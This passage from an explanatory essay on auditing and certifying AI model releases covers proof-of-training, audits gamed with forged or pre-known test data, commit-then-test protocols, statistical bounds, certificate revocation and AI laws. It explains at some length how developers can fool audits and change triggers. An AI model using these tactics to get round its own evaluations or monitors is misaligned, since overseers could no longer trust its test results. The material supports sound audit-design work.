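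A fixed list of tests can be too restrictive, because an assessor that notices something odd partway through needs to be free to pursue it. The assessor can add tests as long as the log shows that they came later, so that readers can tell planned tests from those chosen after seeing results. The list also can't reveal tests that the developer ran privately.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run itself. They could examine intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's behavior during training, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in recommending them, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

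This would be expensive, since the assessor would need deep access for far longer than two weeks. The assessor would also need people who can interpret what they find. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can currently assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

### Testing again without notice

A retest after launch would be the nearest equivalent to driving the diesel cars on the road. The assessor opens an ordinary paid account and repeats its tests on the live service without telling the developer. This could catch the relaxed filter. Inspecting the production store in March would have missed it because the engineer hadn't changed the filter yet.

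The retest needs a baseline. The assessor's original tests used no filters, so a low score in April might show only that the filters were working. The assessor would therefore also have to test the complete service before launch.

The comparison also needs enough tasks. If M solved 4% of 200 tasks before launch and 7% of 200 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. The assessor would need about 900 tasks in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

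Keeping the retest secret is difficult because an assessor's burst of requests for attack code looks the same as a criminal's, and the developer's monitoring system may close the account. If the developer exempts the account from monitoring, it knows which customer is the assessor and could treat that customer differently. A regulator could hold the list of test accounts and step in only when the developer blocks one, though that account would then be useless for further tests.

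A provider's terms may forbid the retest. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, they might have to be open about their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the provider within a fixed period. That notice would have to come after the test, so that the provider doesn't know about the test in advance.

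The same paper warns that providers may optimize for a known set of test questions while the model drifts in other respects. It suggests rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders private ones. Writing private questions requires skilled people, and the questions don't stay private for long, because they pass through the developer's servers when the assessor uses them.

### Asking the people who were there

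Some facts may be hard to find in the files the assessor samples. For example, the engineer who set up the test server may remember that it was still running checkpoint 38. If the terms of access allow it, a private conversation with the engineer is an easy way to find out.

The employee bears much of the risk. If only three people knew about the server, their manager can guess who spoke, even if the report names nobody. The developer is also at risk, because an engineer who misremembers could start a false accusation. The assessor can protect both by treating the conversation as a lead. It could ask for the start-up records of every test server, not just that one, and base its finding on the line in those records that shows which file the server loaded.

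## What if the audit data were forged or known in advance?

Suppose M's developer signs a manifest of M's training data, like the one for the model's own files, and logs it on the day training starts. If a newspaper later asks about one of its articles, the developer can show whether the manifest lists that article.

The signature proves that the developer listed these files by that date. But the developer may have trained M on files that aren't on the list, or never used some that are. It may have had no right to use the listed files. The files may also be unrepresentative, since a set of patient records that contains only men still has a valid digest.

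*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verifying training "hollow without credible claims about the data". It cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved how to check whether a developer used licensed data correctly and whether it excluded data not licensed for training.

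### Which data produced these weights?

A stronger claim is that the listed data, and nothing else, produced M's weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a model.

The obvious method is to repeat the training. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier reruns some of these stretches to check that they produce the same weights. Rerunning all of them would mean training M again. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which considers this method for a proposed public trust that would supply training data, points out that the developer could cheat by first training on privately scraped data, then starting the recorded run from the resulting weights. Every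 recorded stretch would pass, so the verifier also has to confirm that the run started from scratch.

Choi and colleagues propose checks that need less compute. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed. The verifier can also test whether the model saw a particular item, because a model temporarily overfits to data it has just trained on. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that the protocol doesn't work if the developer doesn't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning.

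Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that this kind of statistical check also can't reliably detect extra data that a developer adds to the declared set. Their own system works during training:

1. Before and after each update, the software takes a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. It adds the fingerprints and a hash of that update's data to a signed hash chain.
3. It replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data and training program really produce the recorded result.

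With 1% of updates replayed, this made training a 2-billion-parameter model at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%. If replaying a bad update always exposes it, a developer that slips in 300 of them has about a 5% chance of escaping detection at that replay rate.

The practical version relies on an obfuscated program for speed. The program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. This is a strong assumption because the developer is the party under suspicion.

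A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this assumption but takes far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* cites an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and M is hundreds of times larger than that network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such a proof doesn't hide the training procedure, because the verifier has to know what it is checking. Many companies treat their training procedure as a trade secret.

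Even a perfect proof of training that required little compute would show only that M resulted from the data the developer chose. Jin and colleagues' method for checking a cloud provider's fine-tuning avoids this problem by assuming that the customer supplies the data. If the hospital sends its own records for fine-tuning, it knows what is in them. That assumption doesn't hold for M, because its developer chose the training data.

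### Honest training on dishonest data

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage can result when audit data is forged or known in advance. In its main example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants the model to be accurate, but the insurer saves money whenever it denies a claim. The insurer keeps the model secret and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it is accurate on the auditor's test set.

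The insurer sees the test set before it commits to a model, so it can choose training data that make the model behave one way on the test items and another way elsewhere. It then trains the model by the agreed procedure, and every proof is valid because the proofs don't cover how the training data were chosen.

The researchers tried this on six public datasets used to study fairness in machine learning, covering employment, income, criminal reoffending, loan risk, credit card default and local crime rates. The main experiments used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. The audit set had 1,000 items, or 500 for the smallest dataset, and the researchers held back 30% of each dataset as fresh data.

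| Property that the audit measured | Model | Result on the audit set | Result on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in the headline example | Decision tree | Over 99% | Under 30% |
| Gap between the rates of favorable decisions for men and women | Decision tree | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| Accuracy, on employment data | Neural network | 88.8% | 69.8% |

A fairness gap of 1 means that everyone in one group gets a favorable decision and nobody in the other group does.

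The neural-network results are preliminary, and none of the experiments involved a large language model, so the study doesn't show how easily M's developer could do the same. A language model is harder to steer this precisely than a decision tree, but it has far more capacity to memorize test questions.

To see whether an auditor could spot forged training data, Luck and colleagues compared it with the audit set using two standard statistical tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread. Neither test flagged the forged data, which resembled the audit set even more closely than honest data did. The researchers also proved that a wide class of similar tests would fail.

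Of nine published schemes for auditing models privately, three were open to this kind of manipulation as designed, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset, as their papers suggest it could. Of the three that were not vulnerable, one makes the provider commit to its model before the customer reveals the test set, and the other two keep checking the model's answers after launch.

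Luck and colleagues stress that they haven't broken anyone's cryptography. The proofs in these schemes work as designed, but they establish less than a reader of the certificate would assume.

### The gap in symbols

Let h be the model, S_train its training data and S_audit the audit set. Let f be the audit's test, which equals 1 if the model passes. For example, f might require at least 95% accuracy on the audit set. The zero-knowledge proof establishes that

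f(h, S_train, S_audit) = 1.

The auditor wants to know whether the model would also pass on data that nobody has seen yet. Let S_test be a new set drawn at random from the population of cases the model will meet, and let p be a high probability, such as 99%. The property the auditor cares about is

Pr[f(h, S_train, S_test) = 1] > p.

The first statement concerns one audit set, while the second concerns nearly every set the auditor might have drawn. A model that has memorized 1,000 audit items satisfies the first. If it gets only 30% of new items right, it fails the second, because its chance of reaching 95% on another 1,000 is practically zero. Adding a proof of correct training to f doesn't help, because the insurer's model passes that too.

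### Commit to the model, then draw the questions

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose changes the order of events:

1. The developer finishes the model and commits to it.
2. The auditor draws test items at random, independently of the model and its training data, and only then reveals them.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on those items.
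4. The auditor accepts or rejects the proof.
5. The auditor retires the items, because the developer has now seen them. The next model needs a new set, as does a second attempt with a revised version of this one.

The developer can no longer fit the model to the questions, because any change to the model would break the commitment.

Their theorem bounds the remaining risk. Suppose the auditor wants a model's true error rate to be at most t. The auditor tests the model on n items and passes it if the observed error rate is at most t + δ, where δ allows for sampling error. A model that meets the limit then fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with at most about the same probability, however dishonest its developer is.

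With 10,000 items and a margin δ of two percentage points, that probability is below 0.1%. But the margin has to be added to t twice. If t is 5%, the auditor passes models with an observed error rate of up to 7% and can vouch only for a true rate of up to 9%. To certify a true rate of at most 5% with this margin, the auditor has to set t at 1% and reject any model that gets more than 3% of the items wrong. A certificate should state t + 2δ, the limit the auditor can vouch for.

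The theorem assumes that nobody can break the commitment or the proof system and that the auditor follows the protocol. If the auditor leaks the questions early, the developer can train the model on them before committing to it. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can draw independent items from the right population. If the auditor waits for the commitment but then picks 1,000 questions from a public collection of 5,000, the developer may have trained on all 5,000. The guarantee would then extend only to the other 4,000 questions in the collection.

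M's assessor could get the same protection without zero-knowledge proofs, because it can run the model itself. Entry A in the log contains the digest of checkpoint 40. If the assessor draws its attack tasks after that entry is logged and runs them on weights with that digest, the developer can't have fitted the checkpoint to the tasks.

If the assessor can't run the model, the proof has to cover only the finished checkpoint. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes this from proving every training update, and notes that the work needed to prove a checkpoint doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* applies the commit-first order to language models. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then picks the texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them.

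The estimated proving time for a text of 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test items would take about 36 hours on one GPU, which is tolerable before a release. The researchers timed individual operations on artificial inputs and added up the results, so a complete proof could take longer.

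The proof covers the model's predictions on a fixed text. M's attack tasks are different because M has to write code, see what happens and try again. The paper warns against reading its certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

The repair also doesn't work for every property. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. This guarantee comes from how the provider trains the model, so the auditor has no test set to redraw. Luck and colleagues found that a provider who knows nothing about the audit can still weaken the guarantee by choosing training data that violate an assumption behind the privacy calculation. They suggest that each person could sign their own record and the provider could prove that every record carries a different person's signature, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

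### How far off can a fresh test be?

A result called Hoeffding's inequality shows how much an auditor can learn from a fresh sample. If the model is fixed before anyone draws the n items, and the items are independent, the chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

| Fresh items | How far the true accuracy could be below the observed figure, with 95% confidence |
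|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points |

If a model gets 99% of 1,000 fresh items right, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 95.1%. The forged decision tree, with a true accuracy below 30%, would have had no realistic chance of scoring that high.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy, so its margin of error is wider than necessary when the observed figure is close to 0% or 100%. M solved 4% of the assessor's 200 attack tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true rate could be as high as 12.7%, while an exact calculation puts the limit at about 7%. Both limits are above 5%, so the test doesn't show that M would solve at most 5% of new tasks of the same kind.

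The items also have to be independent. Suppose an assessor produces 1,000 tasks by making 20 small variations on each of 50 originals. If M always solves either all the variations of an original or none of them, the 1,000 tasks provide only as much information as 50 would, and the margin grows from 3.9 points to 17.

### Public benchmarks

These margins don't apply to a public benchmark, however many questions it has. The 5% in the calculation is the chance of an unlucky draw after the model is fixed. A public benchmark's questions were available before the model was fixed, so the model may depend on them.

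Even if the developer didn't cheat, training data collected from the web may include the benchmark's questions and answers, and the developer may have chosen between checkpoints partly by their scores on the benchmark. Suppose 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in M's training data, and M answers all of them correctly, along with half of the other 400. It scores 80%, but would get only 50% of new questions right. That 30-point error is nearly eight times the margin in the table.

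An auditor could try to establish that the benchmark questions weren't in the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' queries about both with further proofs. An auditor could ask how many benchmark questions appear word for word in the data. This would catch accidental copies but miss questions that somebody had reworded or translated.

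Liu and Sharma's method lets a verifier check whether a developer used a given item in training. But the verifier needs both the model and the training data to catch a developer that falsely denies using an item.

Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a known public dataset, or a private one that the auditor reuses after the developer has learned much of it. In their experiments, the manipulation worked even when the developer knew only a small part of the audit set. A public benchmark score can still be useful for comparing models informally, but an issuer who cites one in a certificate should disclose that the questions were public.

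### Fresh tests of rare dangers

An insurance auditor can get fresh items fairly easily, because customers file new claims every day. Nobody has a similar supply of new cyberattacks on hospitals, let alone attempts to make a biological weapon, so experts have to invent the tasks. If each task takes an expert one working day, 1,000 tasks would take one person about four years, and 10,000 would take about 40. The assessor may then have to start again for the next model.

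The assessor could write a large pool of tasks once and draw a different random part of it for each release. It could also have software generate new versions, for example by setting up simulated networks with different weaknesses. Generated tasks take little work to produce, but the result applies only to the kinds of network the software can generate. Hiding the tasks from the developer would let the assessor reuse them. Protected hardware of the kind Schnabl and colleagues tested can keep them hidden, and Luck and colleagues mention cryptographic methods with the same aim.

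Detecting rare abilities takes very large samples, just as detecting rare substitutions does. If M fails all 200 tasks in a test, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 1.5%.

A low average may not be very reassuring anyway, because the theorem covers tasks drawn at random from a population, and an intruder doesn't choose targets at random. An intruder can try M on hundreds of hospital networks and needs only one success. To find out whether M would succeed on any of them, an assessor has to search for M's strengths as an attacker would, following up whatever looks promising. This search can reveal a danger that a random sample would miss, but Hoeffding's inequality can't turn the results into a success rate, because the assessor chose the tasks in response to M's answers.

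## When does a certificate lapse, and who answers if it was false?

M's certificate expires on 27 September, or earlier if anyone changes the released system. Under those terms, it lapsed within a week of launch, when an engineer raised the filter's threshold. Nobody told the hospital, whose copy of the certificate still passed every signature check.

A certificate that was true when the parties signed it can become unreliable in several ways. The developer may change the weights, system prompt, filters, tools or routing. Somebody may also discover a failure that M always had. For example, if a researcher finds in June that a certain phrasing gets attack code past the filter, every digest still matches, but the committee's reason for approving M no longer holds. A thief may also steal the developer's signing key. The theft doesn't make M less safe, but readers can no longer be sure which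 certificates are genuine.

### Expiry, suspension and revocation

The signers set the expiry date in advance, so the hospital needs only the certificate and a clock to check it. An expiry date helps against slow changes that nobody announces, such as better hacking tools that make the same model more useful to an intruder. A shorter validity period limits how long an outdated certificate can circulate, but the assessor has to renew it more often.

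Suspension is temporary. The signers tell readers not to rely on the certificate while they investigate a reported problem, and they can lift the suspension if the report turns out to be wrong.

Revocation is permanent. The notice should give a reason and the date from which the certificate was wrong. If the hospital signed its contract on 30 March, it relied on a true certificate if the certificate became wrong on 2 April, but on a false one if it was wrong from the start.

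A revocation doesn't alter the file on the hospital's disk, so the signature on it remains valid. The developer has to publish a separate signed notice, and the hospital has to look for it. An intruder, or a developer that doesn't want the hospital to know, could block the notice.

One defence is a short, signed daily message confirming that the certificate is still in force. If the hospital's software doesn't receive a fresh message, it treats the certificate as suspended. A fault in the message service could then cut the hospital off from M, so the hospital might allow a day's grace for urgent work.

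| Event | Status of M's certificate | How the hospital finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September arrives | Expired | It reads the date in the certificate |
| An engineer changes the filter | Lapsed, as far as it covers the service | The daily message stops, or names the change |
| A researcher reports a way past the filter | Suspended | A signed notice from the developer or the assessor |
| Tests confirm the report | Revoked, with a reason and a date | A second notice, which also goes into the public log |
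| A thief steals the developer's key | In doubt until the developer signs again with a new key | The certification authority revokes the old key's identity certificate |

I think either signer should be able to suspend the certificate without the other's consent, but reinstating it should require both. Otherwise the developer could keep the certificate in force after the assessor had lost confidence in it.

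### Which changes call for new tests?

A developer that had to repeat every test after every edit would never finish testing, so regulators usually require action only after a "material change" or a "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall point out that these terms rarely come with clear behavioral thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning, so it wouldn't cover an edit to M's filter.

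Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each of which starts a different obligation:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or introduces a dangerous ability that it lacked | Evaluate the model again in full. Its legal classification may also need another look. |
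| Behavioral drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component change | Somebody modifies a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or computing budget for answers | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. When M's engineer raised the filter's threshold, the developer would have had to disclose the change even if everyone believed it was harmless. The change also helped raise the share of attack tasks that M solved to 15%. That should have set off the capability trigger, but somebody would have had to rerun the tasks to find out. The developer could solve this by making certain component changes, such as any edit to a safety filter, automatically start a small set of capability tests.

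Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviors matter and how much drift is too much. Providers could also game the thresholds, as they could any known set of test questions.

A simpler way to avoid a capability trigger is to spread a large gain over several small updates. Suppose the trigger is a rise of two percentage points, and the developer makes six updates that each add 1.5 points. If it compares each version with the previous one, it never sets off the trigger, although the total rise is nine points. The developer should therefore compare each version with the one that the certificate covers. False alarms are also a problem, because a drift check that runs daily and errs 1% of the time will raise three or four a year, and staff may learn to ignore them.

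Providers will probably resist such rules, which would bring higher costs, more exposure to audits and less freedom to adjust a live service. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Their scheme works best for hosted services like M, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't log what other people do to them.

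The triggers also apply only when the system changes, so they don't cover the researcher's discovery in June. A certificate needs a separate rule for new evidence about an unchanged model.

### Certification that downgrades

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader rule that would cover both cases. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They would therefore have each finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, and review the company again after a major release or serious incident. They would use software to monitor fast-changing parts such as the settings of a live service.

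For M, this could mean attaching conditions to each statement in the certificate. The statement about checkpoint 40 depends only on the weights. The statement that the service poses an acceptable risk also depends on the filters, the prompt and there being no known way around them. When the engineer edits the filter, the statement about the service lapses, but the one about the checkpoint remains valid. The certificate is then no longer an opinion on the service, but it is still useful as a test result for one checkpoint.

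The advantage of an automatic downgrade is that nobody has to decide to embarrass the company. A developer with paying customers has a reason to put off deciding whether a problem is serious enough to revoke the certificate.

But software can check only the conditions written down in a form it can read. M's filter threshold was in a settings file that the certificate didn't list, so the downgrade wouldn't have happened. The monitoring software may also run on the developer's own servers, where the developer could give it the old settings.

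Under a strict rule, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would void the certificate. The assessor could avoid this by agreeing in advance to a narrow list of permitted changes, each of which the developer would still have to log.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require AI developers to keep records or submit to audits, though most of the audit duties haven't started yet:

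| Law or agreement | Who must act | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of models such as M | Keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses, or of AI in regulated products | Build in automatic event logs, sign a declaration of conformity, and keep the documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
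| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. | Publish transparency reports, report incidents and file a disclosure statement. Later, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents within 72 hours and file disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
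| California SB 813 | A state agency | Set criteria for approving independent verification organisations and procedures for removing them | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state and give each client a signed and dated statement about the audit | 1 January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

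M is a general-purpose model, so its developer would fall under the first row. If a company built a system on M to decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first, that system would be high-risk, and its provider would have the duties in the second row. EU lawmakers postponed those duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering how a release certificate is issued, expires and is withdrawn. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess a system, the resulting certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a product. The outside body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer complies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that come from a system's continued learning after launch don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented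 them at the first assessment. For most listed uses, however, the provider assesses its own system.

The Act also requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is rather short for a dispute. If the patient-sorting system went live in March and a court asked for its first week of logs in November, the provider could already have lawfully deleted them.

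### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI safety laws to require annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The other two are California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

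The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses several problems that evaluators have met in voluntary arrangements. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

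But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether M was fit for release. An annual audit also can't keep pace with a service that engineers edit every week. The law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer must describe in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Abraham and Bucknall complain about this vagueness, which leaves the decision with the company that would have to do the extra work.

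The attack on the hospital might not be reportable. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack on one hospital, with an intruder directing M, probably wouldn't meet either test.

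New York's law is broadly similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements as common features. Levi and colleagues point out that New York sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 people instead of 50, and covers only models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

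### California regulates the auditors

California's two new laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, are mainly about who may audit. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance.

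The second law is stricter. According to its official summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering from 2029. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. This statement concerns procedure, so an auditor could sign it truthfully even if the developer had shown it the wrong checkpoint.

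### Do any of these rules require cryptography?

None of these laws appears to require a cryptographic signature or a tamper-evident log, and neither does the Accord as the press has described it. The EU's declaration of conformity can carry a handwritten or electronic signature. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature but doesn't specify what kind. It also requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a machine-readable file can still be easy to alter. The EU's event logs must be automatic, but the Act doesn't require a hash chain or a witness.

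A developer could therefore comply with Illinois law by keeping a signed PDF in a folder for the required period. If somebody replaced page 12 in the third year, the signature on the last page would look the same. Logging a digest of the report on the day it arrived would take almost no effort, and the Illinois text does not forbid it.

### What a signature changes in a dispute

If the hospital sues M's developer and produces the certificate, the developer can't easily deny having issued it. It could claim that a thief used its key, but it would then have to explain why it never revoked the key or objected to the log entry. The two sides therefore don't need to argue about who said what, and when.

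They would still have plenty to argue about. The exact rules vary between countries, but a claim based on a false statement usually raises these questions:

1. Was the statement false when the developer signed it? The expert's result of 15% in September doesn't prove this, because the filter changed after launch.
2. Did the developer know that it was false, or not care whether it was true? If so, the claim may amount to deceit. If the developer believed the statement but should have checked it more carefully, the claim is one of negligence.
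3. Did the hospital rely on the statement?
4. Did that reliance cause the loss?

The last two questions are awkward for the hospital. It was a customer of M, but its loss came from an intruder who used M against it. The intruder could have done this even if the hospital had never seen the certificate. The hospital might have a better claim that the developer was careless in how it released or ran M, with the certificate as evidence of what the developer knew. A thorough record can then be quite damaging to the company that kept it. The certificate records that M failed a test without filters and that the committee made a filter a condition of release, and the change records show that an engineer weakened that filter within a week.

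Under SB 813, when somebody claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit that met one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can count the audit in the developer's favor and still rule against the developer. Failing to meet one of those standards doesn't by itself create liability.

### Penalties for false statements

| Law | Penalty |
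|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Generally up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving such information to authorities or assessment bodies that ask for it |
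| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to correct false information in a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day. |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same limits of $1 million and $3 million for violations of the Act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor can lose its designation or registration. Under AB 1405, the agency can also refer it to the attorney general. |

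Illinois bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate how far they have followed their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a statement that the developer believed but never checked might not qualify.

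The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that counts as large under the Illinois law. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's 3% fine would be $300 million.

Only the attorney general can sue for the larger Illinois penalties, but the state's emergency management agency can impose the daily fines over disclosure statements after a hearing. The Illinois law gives the hospital no right to sue, but it preserves any rights the hospital has under other laws, so the hospital could still sue for negligence or breach of contract. The White House Accord has no legal force, so breaking it carries no penalty in itself. But a company that publicly claimed to be following the Accord when it wasn't might still break other laws on misleading statements.

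### When the assessor was deceived

In the earlier example, the server had loaded checkpoint 38, so the assessor's signed statement that it had tested checkpoint 40 was false, although the assessor believed it.

This isn't deceit by the assessor, because it neither knew the statement was false nor ignored an obvious doubt. It might be negligence if a competent assessor would have computed the digest on the test server itself. That would depend largely on what the assessor promised to check. An assessor that saw only an interface takes a risk by writing "We tested checkpoint 40." It could truthfully have written "We tested a server that the developer told us was running checkpoint 40", which would have warned the reader that it was relying on the developer's word. The hospital may also have to show that the assessor owed it a duty of care, which is harder if the assessor's only contract was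 with the developer.

The Illinois penalties apply to developers and don't mention auditors, so a deceived auditor would face little risk under that law. Any liability for an auditor that joined in the deception would have to come from another law. When California's agency writes the rules for suspending or removing an organisation, it has to consider material misrepresentations, inadequate documentation and failure to follow appropriate standards. The law doesn't say how the agency should treat an innocent misrepresentation, but the inclusion of inadequate documentation suggests that an assessor with good records would be in a much better position.

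Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This combination seems sensible. A small non-profit without protection might refuse to sign anything about a model that could cause a billion dollars of damage, but if its protection were unconditional, it would have less reason to check which checkpoint the server had loaded.

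Whatever its liability, an assessor that discovers the deception should withdraw its signature at once, and its contract should let it do so without the developer's consent. The withdrawal goes into the log as a new entry. If the assessor also logged its requests for the server's start-up records in March, and the developer's replies, a court can see which of them supplied the false information.
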